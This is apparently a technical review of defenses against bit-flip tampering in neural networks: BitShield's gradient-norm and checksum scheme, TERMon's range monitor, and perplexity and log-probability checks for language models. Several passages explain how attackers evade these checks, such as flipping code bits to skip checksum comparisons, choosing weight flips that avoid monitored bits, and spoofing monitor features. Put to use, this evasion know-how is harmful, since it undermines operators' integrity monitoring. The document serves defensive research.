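Before deployment, the operator runs every training image through the compiled model and records the smallest, average and largest norm, $G_{min}$, $G_{avg}$ and $G_{max}$. BitShield then widens the range by a margin e:

$$L = G_{min} - e\,(G_{avg}-G_{min}), \qquad U = G_{max} + e\,(G_{max}-G_{avg})$$

An input passes if its norm lies between L and U. Chen and colleagues set e to 0.3 in their main tests. The rule uses only three recorded numbers and is quick to apply. But it depends on extreme values, so one odd training image can widen the range for every later input.

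Suppose the training norms run from 30 to 90 with an average of 65. With e = 0.3, L is 19.5 and U is 97.5. The table applies this range to five cases with invented values.

| Case | Confidence factor | Feature size | Norm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model, 95% "dog" | 1.7 | 40 | 68 | No |
| Intact model, 50% "dog" and 50% "cat" | 1.6 | 40 | 64 | No |
| Damaged early layer, features ten times larger | 1.8 | 400 | 720 | Yes |
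| Damaged early layer, features close to zero | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Damaged last layer, 95% "truck" for the same dog | 1.7 | 40 | 68 | No |

Damage in early layers often changes the size of the features, and the check is well suited to catching this. It is much weaker against damage to the last layer. Unlike CFDR's loss, BitShield's norm depends on that layer, through p, but it can't distinguish a confident right answer from an equally confident wrong one. The swap of "dog" and "truck" weights that CFDR misses would also leave every norm unchanged.

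A single bit flip might escape the check. If a flip in the exponent makes one last-layer weight huge and positive, its class gets almost all the probability whenever the matching feature is active. The confidence factor then rises from 1.7 to at most 1.8, an increase of 6%, even if the model gives the same answer to nearly every image. Extending the check back by one layer should help, because the gradient reaching that layer is multiplied by W. Chen and colleagues do not report results by attacked layer, so it is unclear how often such flips escaped their check.

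### How an attacker can switch off a checksum

Many models run inside a framework such as PyTorch, which reads a description of the network and calls the right routines. Chen and colleagues instead used TVM, a compiler that produces a single program containing all the instructions for running the network.

Chen and colleagues measured how much damage flips in these instructions could do by flipping every bit in the code of 13 compiled classifiers, one at a time. On average, 2.9% of the bits reduced the model to random guessing. That amounted to between 11,588 and 45,369 dangerous bits per program, and about 80% of them made the model give one fixed answer to most inputs. Using low-precision weights in three of the classifiers did not reliably protect them. The number of dangerous bits fell by more than half in two but rose in the third.

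An attacker may not need the exact program to find such bits. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), a companion study by the same group, found that a large share of them carry over between programs with the same network structure.

A checksum over the code would change after any of these flips, but the program also relies on code to compare it with the recorded checksum and raise an alarm if they differ. Chen and colleagues give an example in which one flipped bit turns an instruction that copies a value into two that end the current function. The program skips everything after that point, including any checksum comparison. A checksum over the weights has the same weakness if its comparison is part of the compiled program.

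### Tying the checksum to the gradient

BitShield avoids relying on a single comparison by making the gradient calculation depend on the code checksum. At compile time, it scrambles numbers that the calculation needs, using the checksum of the intact code as a key. At runtime, the program computes the checksum again and uses the result to unscramble them. In simplified form, if W is one of these numbers, M the scrambling operation, $c_0$ the recorded checksum and $c^*$ the one computed at runtime, then

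$$M^{-1}\big(c^*,\,M(c_0,W)\big) = W \quad\text{only if}\quad c^* = c_0$$

Chen and colleagues use the XOR operation, which flips each bit of a number where the key has a 1. For example, XOR turns the bits 1011 into 1101 with the key 0110, and applying the same key again restores 1011. Applying the key 0111 to 1101 instead gives 1010, not the original 1011. Some of the wrong bits will probably be exponent bits, so a mismatched checksum is likely to push the norm far outside its range.

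The compiler also spreads the scrambling steps over many places in the program and mixes them with other instructions, so an attacker has no single jump to disable. Skipping the gradient calculation also produces an abnormal result.

BitShield adds ordinary checksum comparisons before each layer and crashes the program if a checksum doesn't match. An attacker can skip these comparisons as described above, but they stop simpler attacks before the damaged code has done much. The checksums use Adler-32, which is based on sums of the bytes, so a single flipped bit always changes the result.

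The checksum covers the code but not the weights, so only the gradient check can detect weight tampering. The checksum also doesn't cover the final comparison with L and U, which Chen and colleagues leave to the user of the program. If that comparison runs on the same machine, an attacker could disable it too. The paper's tests did not cover this, because the attackers changed only the compiled model.

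### Attackers who know the defense

The tests used ten compiled image classifiers with full-precision weights. ResNet50, GoogLeNet and DenseNet121 each ran on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), and ResNet50 also ran on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues simulated the memory faults. They set up five memory types with 0.16 to 64.5 flippable bits per million, based on a survey of 40 memory modules, and generated 50 modules of each type with flippable bits in different places.

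All three attackers knew the model, the defense and which bits they could flip. An attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points without causing an alarm or a crash. The first attacker flipped code bits to do as much damage as possible, and the second chose code bits that did just enough damage to succeed. The third attacked the weights with progressive bit search, the method also used against CFDR, but avoided the bits that most affected the gradient check.

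Without BitShield, both code attackers always succeeded, and the weight attacker succeeded 96.2% of the time. The table shows the results of 7,500 attempts on protected models.

| Outcome | Code attacks | Weight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker found no usable bits | 2,346 | 88 |
| Gradient check raised an alarm | 1,254 | 2,225 |
| Checksum comparison crashed the program | 1,257 | 0 |
| Too little loss of accuracy | 143 | 0 |
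| Attack succeeded | 0 | 187 |
| Total | 5,000 | 2,500 |

Chen and colleagues report that BitShield mitigated 97.51% of attacks, averaged over the three attackers, two of whom targeted code and never succeeded. For weight tampering, the figure is 92.52%. Both figures count attempts in which the attacker gave up before flipping any bits, so neither is a detection rate. Of the 2,412 weight attacks that went ahead, the gradient check caught 92.2%.

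The weight attacker's success rate also varied widely between models. It was 1.2% on the most resistant classifiers, but 16.0% on ResNet50 and 24.8% on GoogLeNet, both with CIFAR-10. After successful attacks, accuracy averaged 54%, compared with about 89% for the clean models. The norm therefore sometimes stayed within its range even though the model had lost more than a third of its accuracy. The product formula allows this if the model's wrong answers have high confidence and the features keep their usual size.

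Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker avoided more of the bits that influenced the check. With little or no avoidance, they almost never succeeded. At the strongest setting, where the attacker could rule out up to 90% of those bits, the success rate rose to 15.29%. This attacker only filtered a list of bits from an existing search. An attacker who searched directly for flips that lower accuracy while keeping the norm between L and U might succeed more often. Others could test this using the code and scripts that Chen and colleagues have released on the project's page, *Artifact for “BitShield”*.

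The results don't show how quickly an operator would notice an attack. BitShield checks individual inputs, but Chen and colleagues count whole attacks as detected or missed, and do not say how many inputs had to raise an alarm. If one was enough, the detection rate per input could be low. A check that flagged only 2% of a damaged model's inputs would have an 87% chance of raising at least one alarm in 100 inputs. Because a flipped weight stays flipped, a busy server may still catch the attack soon enough, but a device that classifies a few images an hour is less likely to.

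The accuracy measurements may also be coarse. All nine clean accuracies for the smaller datasets are whole multiples of 1/130, which suggests that Chen and colleagues measured each one on 130 images. A loss of 3 points would then correspond to four images.

Simulation made the attacks easier in some respects. For example, attackers could always move the model's data onto the right memory cells, which is difficult on a real machine. But simulation left out other effects of hammering real memory, including flips that the attacker did not intend. The tests covered only classifiers. Chen and colleagues expect the method to work for any model with computable gradients, but compilers offered only partial support for language models at the time. None of the attackers tried to install a backdoor (see "Weight changes that ordinary inputs do not reveal").

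### Choosing the margin

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of changing the margin, which Wang and colleagues did not do for CFDR's δ. They used ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and GoogLeNet trained on MNIST, with the most vulnerable type of memory. False alarms are flags on test images from the model's own dataset. Foreign images came from the other model's dataset and from ten ImageNet classes. The last column gives the change in the weight attacker's success rate compared with e = 0.3. Each cell lists the ResNet50 value first.

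| e | False alarms | Foreign images flagged | Change in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00% / 0.20% | 6.93% / 6.16% | 0 / 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.00% / 0.00% | 1.32% / 0.01% | reference |
| 0.4 | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.81% / 0.00% | 0 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.37% / 0.00% | 0 / 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.27% / 0.00% | 0 / 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0 / +8 |

Chen and colleagues recommend a value between 0.3 and 0.6. With e = 0.3, neither model raised a false alarm on its own test images. Each test set has 10,000 images, so a true rate of up to about 0.03% is compatible with this result. Because BitShield checks every input, a service that handles a million images a day could still have up to about 300 false alarms a day.

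Removing the margin did not catch any more attacks. This suggests that the missed attacks produced norms well inside the range of the training data, so an operator could not have caught them by tightening e. The range also accepts almost 99% of images from the wrong dataset, so it is wide enough that a damaged model's norms can easily stay within it.

At e = 1, the attacker's success against GoogLeNet rose by 8 points, or four more successes if there were 50 attempts. The lower limit may have stopped having any effect. With e = 1, L equals $2G_{min} - G_{avg}$, which is negative whenever the smallest training norm is less than half the average. A norm can't be negative, so the check would no longer detect features or confidence that had collapsed toward zero. In the invented example above, L would be −5, and the model with a norm of 0.2 would pass.

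### Comparison with Aegis, DeepAttest and NeuroPots

Chen and colleagues compare BitShield with three earlier defenses of considerably different designs. They use only attacks on weights, because none of the three protects compiled code.

*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds small classifiers to a network's hidden layers and lets each image leave at one of several randomly chosen exits. A flipped weight then has no effect on images that leave before reaching it. This is meant to make targeted attacks, such as backdoors, require more flips, but Aegis does not raise an alarm when an attack occurs.

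DeepAttest (2019) embeds a fingerprint in the weights by fine-tuning them, then recomputes the fingerprint at runtime and compares it with the expected value.

*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) plants decoys for attackers who search for sensitive bits. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation that enters it, as in the last-layer formula above, so the method enlarges the activations of a few "honey neurons" to give their outgoing weights large gradients. These weights then look like good targets, and a checksum has to cover only them, about 0.5% of the total in a ResNet-34. A small backup lets the system restore them.

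| Defense | Accuracy lost on the intact model (points) | Share of weight attacks mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 1.24 | 63.76% |
| DeepAttest | at most 0.09 | 90.00% |
| NeuroPots | 1.38 | 100.00% |
| BitShield | 0 | 92.52% |

BitShield does not reduce accuracy because it leaves the weights unchanged, and it added only 2.47% to running time on average (see "What the checks cost beside normal inference"). But the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because Chen and colleagues appear to have copied the Aegis results from Wang and colleagues instead of running Aegis under their own conditions. The Aegis figures exactly match the averages of Wang and colleagues' results. Attack success averaged 36.24% over their 24 tests with informed attackers, and subtracting this from 100% gives 63.76%. Their eight models lost an average of 1.24 points of accuracy.

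Wang and colleagues worked under very different conditions. They attacked low-precision versions of ResNet32 and VGG16 with 50 bit flips and measured how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. Their 36% is the share of relevant inputs that produced that answer, so it is not comparable to the 7% of attack attempts that escaped detection.

The perfect score for NeuroPots also depends on what the attacker knows and can access. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot reach the checksum detector or the backup weights, which could be stored in a protected part of the processor. They do not aim to repair the model after an attack by someone who knows exactly where the decoys are, because that attacker could bypass the defense completely. BitShield's tests allowed the attacker to flip bits in the checking code.

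For detecting weight changes alone, these figures give no reason to prefer BitShield to a full checksum whose comparison routine is out of the attacker's reach. BitShield's advantage is in compiled programs that have no protected place for that routine. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025), a later defense for the same setting, inserts random dummy operations during inference so that an attacker's carefully chosen bit flips, in code or weights, have an effect closer to that of random flips. It does not try to detect tampering.

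## Range checks on activations and outputs

BitShield's gradient norm is the product of two numbers that the model already computes, its confidence and the size of its last features. A monitor could read such numbers directly while the model runs, without a gradient or a loss. The simplest method is to record the normal range of each number on the clean model and flag any input whose value falls outside it. If this catches as much tampering as a contrastive loss does, an operator doesn't need the special training that CFDR requires.

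### Why most harmful random flips are easy to see

Most range checks are applied to activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) recorded the smallest and largest activations at many points in three ImageNet classifiers, using 143,000 training images. They then flipped single random bits in the weights. Only about 2% of the flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and over 99% of those were in the top exponent bit.

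In these 32-bit models, such a flip turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3 × 10^36. Activations in ResNet-50, one of the classifiers, normally stay below about 45, so the change is easy to detect. The check caught about 99% or more of the harmful faults in all three models.

*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a monitor that detects damaged inputs as well as damaged memory. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of activations. The monitor adds up each grid and takes percentiles of the sums. A memory fault typically moves the top percentile a long way, while noise or blur in the image moves many percentiles a little. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on these percentiles, then decides whether something is wrong. The monitor reached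 up to about 96% precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and 98% recall (the share of errors it caught), and usually needed only two or three layers. For the object detector YOLO, two of 75 layers were enough.

This monitor needs no labels at runtime, but its decision tree was trained on simulated faults and may not detect other kinds of damage. Its precision also depends on how common faults are. About two-thirds of the test data was faulty, whereas almost all inputs to a deployed model are normal, so a larger share of alarms would be false in deployment.

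### TERMon's eight features

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor for small devices that learns only from clean data. The paper is due to be presented at the AISec security workshop in November 2026. The monitor records eight numbers, or features, for each image. The last column of the table follows from where each feature is measured.

| Feature | Where it is measured | Weights that can affect it |
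|---|---|---|
| Mean of the input values | Input image | None |
| Standard deviation of the input values | Input image | None |
| Mean activation | First convolutional layer | First layer only |
| Share of activations equal to zero | First convolutional layer | First layer only |
| Largest activation | First fully connected layer | All layers up to this one |
| Highest class probability | Output | All |
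| Gap between the two highest probabilities | Output | All |
| Entropy of the probabilities | Output | All |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. The earlier example of 95% "dog", with the rest split equally among nine classes, has an entropy of 0.31.

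Tampering cannot change the first two features, which TERMon includes because it is also meant to detect unusual inputs. Damage to the final layer can show up only in the three output features, which contain little information about confident mistakes. A clean classifier often gives its answer a probability close to 1, so a damaged model that does the same for wrong answers probably stays within the normal range.

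Confident errors are a more serious problem for methods that use confidence to decide whether to check the model at all. *EPSILON* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) uses a network that can give its answer at several points, called exits, and looks for abnormal weights only if confidence is low at every exit. A fault that makes the model confidently wrong therefore never triggers the check. Khalil and Hoque report accuracy after repair, but not how often the check detected a fault.

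### Dividing the false-positive budget

TERMon's operator first chooses a false-positive budget α, the share of clean inputs that the monitor may flag. The monitor divides this budget equally among the d features, and then between the low and high ends of each feature's range. For feature j and predicted class c, the range is

$$[\ell_{c,j},\,h_{c,j}] = \left[Q_{\alpha/2d},\;Q_{1-\alpha/2d}\right]$$

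where Q is a quantile of that feature over clean inputs that the model assigned to class c. With α = 1% and eight features, each limit cuts off the most extreme 0.0625% of values. Each feature then flags about 0.125% of the clean inputs used to set the ranges, and all eight together flag at most 1%.

The monitor keeps separate ranges for each class without labels, because it uses the model's predicted class both to set the ranges and to check images at runtime. The tests used 50,000 training images, about 5,000 for each of the ten classes, so only about three images lay beyond each limit. The limits therefore depend on a few unusual images, though less than BitShield's limits, which start from the single most extreme value. On 8,000 test images, TERMon flagged 1.03% of the clean model's inferences, very close to the budget.

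An operator who cares only about tampering could drop the two input features, which use a quarter of the budget. This would allow slightly narrower ranges on the other six.

### Why one unusual feature is enough

TERMon flags an inference if any feature is outside its range. Combining the deviations into one score instead can hide a large change in a single feature. Suppose one of eight features is six times its normal spread away from its average and the other seven are half a spread away. The average deviation is 1.19 spreads, slightly lower than for a harmless image with all eight features 1.2 spreads away.

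Sateesan and Dushku saw this effect with low-contrast images, which mainly change the standard deviation of the input values. With about 1% of clean images flagged, checking the standard deviation alone caught 82.4% of the most severely altered images. A combined score that used all eight features and accounted for their correlations caught 27.6%.

Using more features did not necessarily improve detection. The combined score caught 66.4% of inferences from a heavily damaged model when it used the eight features, but only 1.3% when it used 128 activation averages from the last convolutional layer. Most of those averages had barely changed, and they masked the larger changes in the few others.

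Checking features separately can miss many small changes, because each feature can stay within its range. Geissler and colleagues found this pattern in noisy images, and TERMon flagged only 5.1% of images with the most severe impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels.

### Results on randomly damaged models

The main tests used a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 600,000 parameters, 32-bit weights and 84.0% accuracy. In each of three separate sequences, Sateesan and Dushku flipped more and more random weight bits in the same model. At six points in each sequence, they measured accuracy and the share of 8,000 test inferences that TERMon flagged. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, followed by the share flagged.

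| Bits flipped | First sequence | Second sequence | Third sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.0 / 1.0% | 72.7 / 100% | 0.0 / 1.0% |
| 50 | 49.6 / 66.6% | 72.7 / 100% | −0.1 / 1.0% |
| 100 | 49.6 / 66.5% | 72.7 / 100% | 0.0 / 1.0% |
| 200 | 49.6 / 66.6% | 73.3 / 100% | 0.0 / 1.1% |
| 500 | 61.8 / 81.4% | 73.3 / 100% | 73.7 / 100% |

Eight of the 18 models kept their accuracy, and TERMon flagged them about as often as the clean model. For the other ten, which lost accuracy, it flagged an average of 88.1% of inferences. The lowest rate was 66.5%, but a changed weight stays changed, so TERMon can detect it on later inferences. TERMon therefore raises an alarm only after two flags in three inferences (see "Thresholds, false alarms and changed inputs").

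The average has less support than ten distinct results would give it. Three models from the first sequence have the same 49.6-point loss, probably caused by one or a few flips between the 10th and the 50th. The ten models show only five distinct levels of damage, all severe. No model lost between 0.2 and 49.6 points, so the tests don't show how TERMon responds to a loss of 5 or 20 points.

A version with one set of ranges for all classes averaged 88.1%, the same as the version with separate ranges for each class. Sateesan and Dushku attribute the detections mainly to unusually large activations, so the simpler check from 2021 might have caught most of the same faults.

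When the tests were repeated with 8-bit floating-point weights, five of 18 models fell to about 10% accuracy, and TERMon flagged every inference from them. But all five contained weights that had become "not a number", a special code for an invalid value, and a program can search for that code directly.

In one sequence, the damage present after 100 flips had disappeared after 200. If the flips accumulated, another flip must have hit the same invalid weight, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 6,000. The flips may therefore not have been cumulative as described.

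Models with 8-bit or 4-bit integer weights lost almost no accuracy even after 500 random bit flips, so they were not a useful test of detection. Sateesan and Dushku leave deliberately chosen flips, which can do far more damage, to future work.

### Unfamiliar and altered images

TERMon was much weaker at detecting unusual inputs to an intact model. It flagged 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10. Among the most severely altered CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 76.2% of those with low contrast and 15.3% of those with fog, but less than 6% of those with any other type of change. This weakness is partly an advantage for an operator who wants to detect only tampering, because unusual inputs cause fewer false alarms.

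Sateesan and Dushku also tested adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make an intact model give a wrong answer. TERMon flagged 16.1% of the images that fooled the model in one standard attack, PGD, but only 1.3% in another, FGSM. With a single set of ranges for all classes, the PGD figure fell to 4.1%. The class ranges did help here, because the monitor compared each image with the normal range for the class the model had wrongly predicted.

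The same mechanism could reveal a change that CFDR and BitShield both miss. If an attacker swaps the final-layer weights for "dog" and "truck", TERMon will compare each dog photograph with the ranges for trucks. Some photographs might fall outside those ranges, but the adversarial results suggest that most would not. Sateesan and Dushku did not test such a swap.

### Attackers who choose their bits

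TERMon's threat model excludes attackers who can alter the monitor or the features it receives. This exclusion matters because the current prototype computes the features in software on an ordinary processor and uses dedicated hardware only to compare them with the ranges. An attacker who controlled that software could send normal values to the hardware. The threat model also excludes weight changes designed to keep every feature within its range.

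*BARE-AI* describes a monitor that collects statistics such as the mean, variance and entropy of each layer's activations. Classifiers trained on clean and attacked runs then use these statistics to decide whether the weights have changed. The monitor detected 95% to 96% of attacks by progressive bit search on three ImageNet models. When attackers tried to suppress changes in the monitored statistics, accuracy was still at least 93.8%.

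BARE-AI reports a surprisingly high 91.3% detection accuracy for single random bit flips, with a 4.2% false alarm rate. TERMon flagged all three models with one flipped bit at the same rate as clean models. A classifier that sees every layer might detect changes too small to affect the answers, but BARE-AI's figures for single flips are hard to reconcile with its own results by bit type. Its accuracy was only 70% to 75% for the fraction bits, which make up 23 of the 32 bits in a weight. Even at the best reported accuracy for each bit type, flips spread evenly across the 32 bits would average about 81%. The single flips may therefore have favored the more damaging bits.

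It is also unclear whether the detector is fully label-free. "Loss" appears among its most informative features but not in the list of statistics the hardware collects. If "loss" means the ordinary classification loss, computing it would require the correct labels.

### Detection in proportion to harm

Sateesan and Dushku present it as an advantage that TERMon does not flag harmless flips. Restoring a model on a satellite or a remote sensor may mean interrupting its work and sending data over a slow link. With TERMon, unlike with a checksum, the device could keep running until the model's behavior changed.

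This lack of an alarm is a defect if the operator needs to know about any unauthorized change. In the third test sequence, 200 bits had changed with no sign of trouble, and by 500 flips the model was useless. A checksum could have given a warning long before that. If an attacker caused the flips, the early ones would also have shown that someone had access to the memory, which matters even if they did no damage.

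TERMon flags changes in eight features, which are only a proxy for harm. In the first sequence, the model with 34.4% accuracy gave wrong answers for 65.6% of images, and TERMon flagged about the same share. But Sateesan and Dushku don't report whether these were the same images. A backdoor may also cause no change that the range check can detect (see "Weight changes that ordinary inputs do not reveal").

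A check on stored weights can also ignore small changes, but the size of a change imperfectly predicts its effect. *SANAI* (2026) embeds check bits in 8-bit weights and compares two designs. One detects every single-bit flip, while the other mostly ignores flips that change a weight only slightly. The second design detected all flips in the second-highest bit and half of those in the next bit down. But it missed flips in the highest bit because they change a weight by 128, which leaves the check value the same. Another setting fixed this but roughly halved detection for the next two bits.

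### Compared with the contrastive loss

TERMon is much easier to add to an existing classifier than CFDR. It needs clean, unlabeled images to set its ranges, but no retraining, projection head or altered views. It also checks each image separately, whereas CFDR needs a batch.

Both methods can also use inputs other than live traffic. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (2023) proposes feeding the model one specially designed input and checking the distribution of its outputs. Changes in live inputs can't affect this test, but it requires a separate run of the model, and an attacker who knew the test input could try to keep the model's outputs on it unchanged.

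The two monitors were tested on different kinds of damage, and there appears to be no published test of both on the same attacked models. Sateesan and Dushku report detection and false-positive rates only for random flips. Wang and colleagues tested CFDR on deliberate attacks, including the two mild gradient descent attacks described earlier, but did not report either rate.

Those two attacks are the best reason to think that a self-supervised loss might detect tampering that a range check misses. Random flips in the top exponent bit produce activations large enough for a range check to detect. The gradient descent attack penalizes large changes, so it could keep every activation within its usual range while making the encoder less consistent between two views of the same photograph. TERMon's eight features do not measure that consistency. Running TERMon on the same two attacked models would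 show whether the extra training improves detection.

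## Next-token loss and output probabilities in language models

CFDR needs a specially trained encoder because an ordinary classifier's loss requires labels. For a language model's next-token loss, each next token in the text serves as the label, so an operator can compute the loss on incoming prompts without retraining the model or altering the input. The model already processes every prompt token before it answers, so the extra work is mainly converting its scores at each position into probabilities and looking up the probability of the token that came next.

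Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 10.8.

### How small a rise shows in 1,000 tokens

Suppose a clean model has a perplexity of 8 on ordinary prompts, or a loss of 2.08 per token, and that token losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5. The average loss over 1,000 tokens then has a standard error, or typical distance from the long-run average, of 2.5/√1000 ≈ 0.079. The table compares three hypothetical increases with this noise.

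| Perplexity after damage | Loss per token | Rise in loss | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.53 | 32 |

The rise to 10 is a borderline case. With a threshold of 0.22, the monitor would flag about 0.2% of clean batches but only half of the damaged ones, because the damaged batches' average loss is right at the threshold. Detecting the rise to 8.4 equally well would take about 21,000 tokens. In practice the operator would need more, since tokens from the same document are not independent.

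### What weight faults do to perplexity

*Rotated Robustness* defines a severe failure as perplexity above 100 on a fixed test text. The 500 random-fault trials on OPT-125M described earlier produced 26 such failures, the worst with a perplexity of 6,442. The researchers then ran 1,000 trials on each of four other models at the same fault rate.

| Model | Average flips per trial | Trials above 100 | Highest perplexity |
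|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | about 32,500 |

The last two models received almost the same number of flips, yet one failed once and the other 34 times. In OPT-125M, every failure the researchers traced involved weights that multiply one unusually large activation. That activation reaches about 6, while its neighbors mostly stay within 0.2 of zero, so an error in one of these weights has roughly 30 times the usual effect. An attacker who searches for such weights needs few flips. With progressive bit search, all eight undefended models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips.

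The trials also show that automatic repair can do more damage than the fault. RADAR suppresses any group of weights whose signature no longer matches. The flips were spread over so many groups that RADAR disabled too much of the network, and every trial on all four models ended above 100.

The researchers measured damaged models but did not test a runtime alarm. They used the same text each time, so they did not have to separate the effects of damage from those of unusual prompts. There appears to be no published test of next-token loss as a tamper alarm on live traffic that reports both a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

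Severe failures would be easy to catch, but a model with normal perplexity is not necessarily intact. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of GPU faults during training, notes that models with similar perplexity can differ substantially on practical tasks.

### Prompts, fixed text or the model's own output

User prompts are the most relevant text to measure because they test the model as it is currently used, but they are also the most varied. Standard program code is easier to predict than a list of surnames, so a shift in what users ask can change the loss by far more than 0.22. Separate reference values for each language or type of task would reduce this problem, much as TERMon keeps separate ranges for each predicted class.

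A fixed reference text removes the variation between inputs. If the clean and current models process the same 1,000 tokens, the only remaining noise is small differences in arithmetic, so even the rise from 8 to 8.4 should stand out. Like the one-shot test described earlier, this method requires a separate run of the model, and an attacker may know the input.

*LM-Fix* (2025) describes a runtime tamper detector that runs the model on a fixed input and compares the final-layer output with a stored copy, without computing a loss. This should be more sensitive than comparing losses, because the loss uses only one probability per token. LM-Fix missed a very small fraction of single-bit flips, mostly in the least significant bits, and these did not meaningfully change perplexity. Karamat and colleagues object that one fixed input may leave some weights unused. Error-correcting codes on the weights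 do not require choosing an input (see "What the checks cost beside normal inference").

The model's own output is the least suitable text for measuring next-token loss. If the model samples each token from its own probabilities, the expected loss on that token is the entropy of those probabilities, which is one of the features that TERMon records. This entropy falls as the model becomes more certain, whether or not the text makes sense. A damaged model stuck in a loop might give each repeated token a probability of 0.99, for a loss of only 0.01. A monitor that reacts only to a rise in loss would rate the damaged model better than the clean one.

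Output length may be a better warning in such cases. In *BitHydra* (2025), flipping one to four bits made over 90% of prompts produce answers that reached the length limit.

Output probabilities can still be useful if the monitor learns which patterns accompany faults. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes RetryTrigger, a runtime detector that gives token probabilities, entropy and response times to a trained classifier. After an alarm, the system repeats part of the computation, which suppressed up to 95.33% of silent errors. However, RetryTrigger is meant for temporary hardware errors, and a changed weight would still be present when the computation is repeated.

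Outputs can also be checked against a clean copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and others that draws one response from the served model and typically 100 from a local reference model. The test ranks the served model's tokens by their probability under the reference model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. If a damaged model assigns high probability to a loop of repeated text, the clean copy would probably assign that text a very low probability.

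### Locating faults with BitFlipScope

BitFlipScope finds the damaged part of a model after someone suspects a fault. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its result to a running vector called the hidden state. If a clean reference model is available, Karamat and colleagues locate the damage without using loss. They run both models on the same inputs and compare the hidden states after each block by cosine similarity. They first suspect the earliest block where the hidden states differ by more than the 99.9th percentile of clean-to-clean differences. They then narrow the search to a layer within that block and use hashes, a type of checksum, to find the changed weights.

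Without a reference, BitFlipScope does use a loss. It multiplies the contribution $F_i$ of one block at a time by a factor α:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha F_i(h_i)$$

For an intact block, values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 change the loss only slightly. For a damaged block, the loss rises sharply when α is above 1 and falls when α is below 1, because the scaling strengthens or weakens the error. BitFlipScope adds up the absolute changes in loss for each block and looks for a block whose total is far from the median.

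Karamat and colleagues injected one flip at a time into four blocks of Llama 3.2 3B and four of Llama 3.1 8B, and the method identified the right block every time. In the smaller model, 64 test questions were enough. Trying eight values of α on 32 blocks takes 256 passes through the model, each over the whole set of questions, but they suggest that two values would be enough, which would take 64 passes.

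The loss in these tests was the negative log probability of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, so the tests needed labels. Next-token loss on ordinary text could replace this loss, but Karamat and colleagues do not report trying it.

It is also unclear how well the method would work as an alarm. They report no false positives on the clean 3B model but don't say how many runs this covers, and they give the threshold as 6 in one place and 3 in another. The damage was also extreme. Accuracy fell from 61% to 3.2% in the 3B model and from 69% to 3.9% in the 8B model. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the damaged models were probably not choosing among the listed answers, and a simple format check could detect that.

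Locating the faulty block is useful mainly because it allows a quick repair. Switching the block off, without retraining, raised accuracy to 51% in the 3B model and 56% in the 8B model.

### Log probabilities from a served model

People who use a language model through an API can't inspect its weights, but they can test whether its outputs have changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed this as a two-sample test, which compares responses from a reference model and from the API to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

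Full responses are an expensive way to do this. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even if nobody has changed the model, partly because the server processes each request together with others. The test therefore repeats the request, usually ten times per sample, and averages each token's log probability. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the averages for token i in the two samples, the test statistic is

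$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

To judge whether S is unusually large, the test pools all the responses, splits them at random many times and recomputes S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits whose S is at least as large as the original.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five models, which they made by fine-tuning on a few examples, removing some weights or adding random noise. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a changed model has a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

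| Test | Output requested | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 1 token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions with known answers | 5 tokens for each of 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Two-sample test on responses | 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

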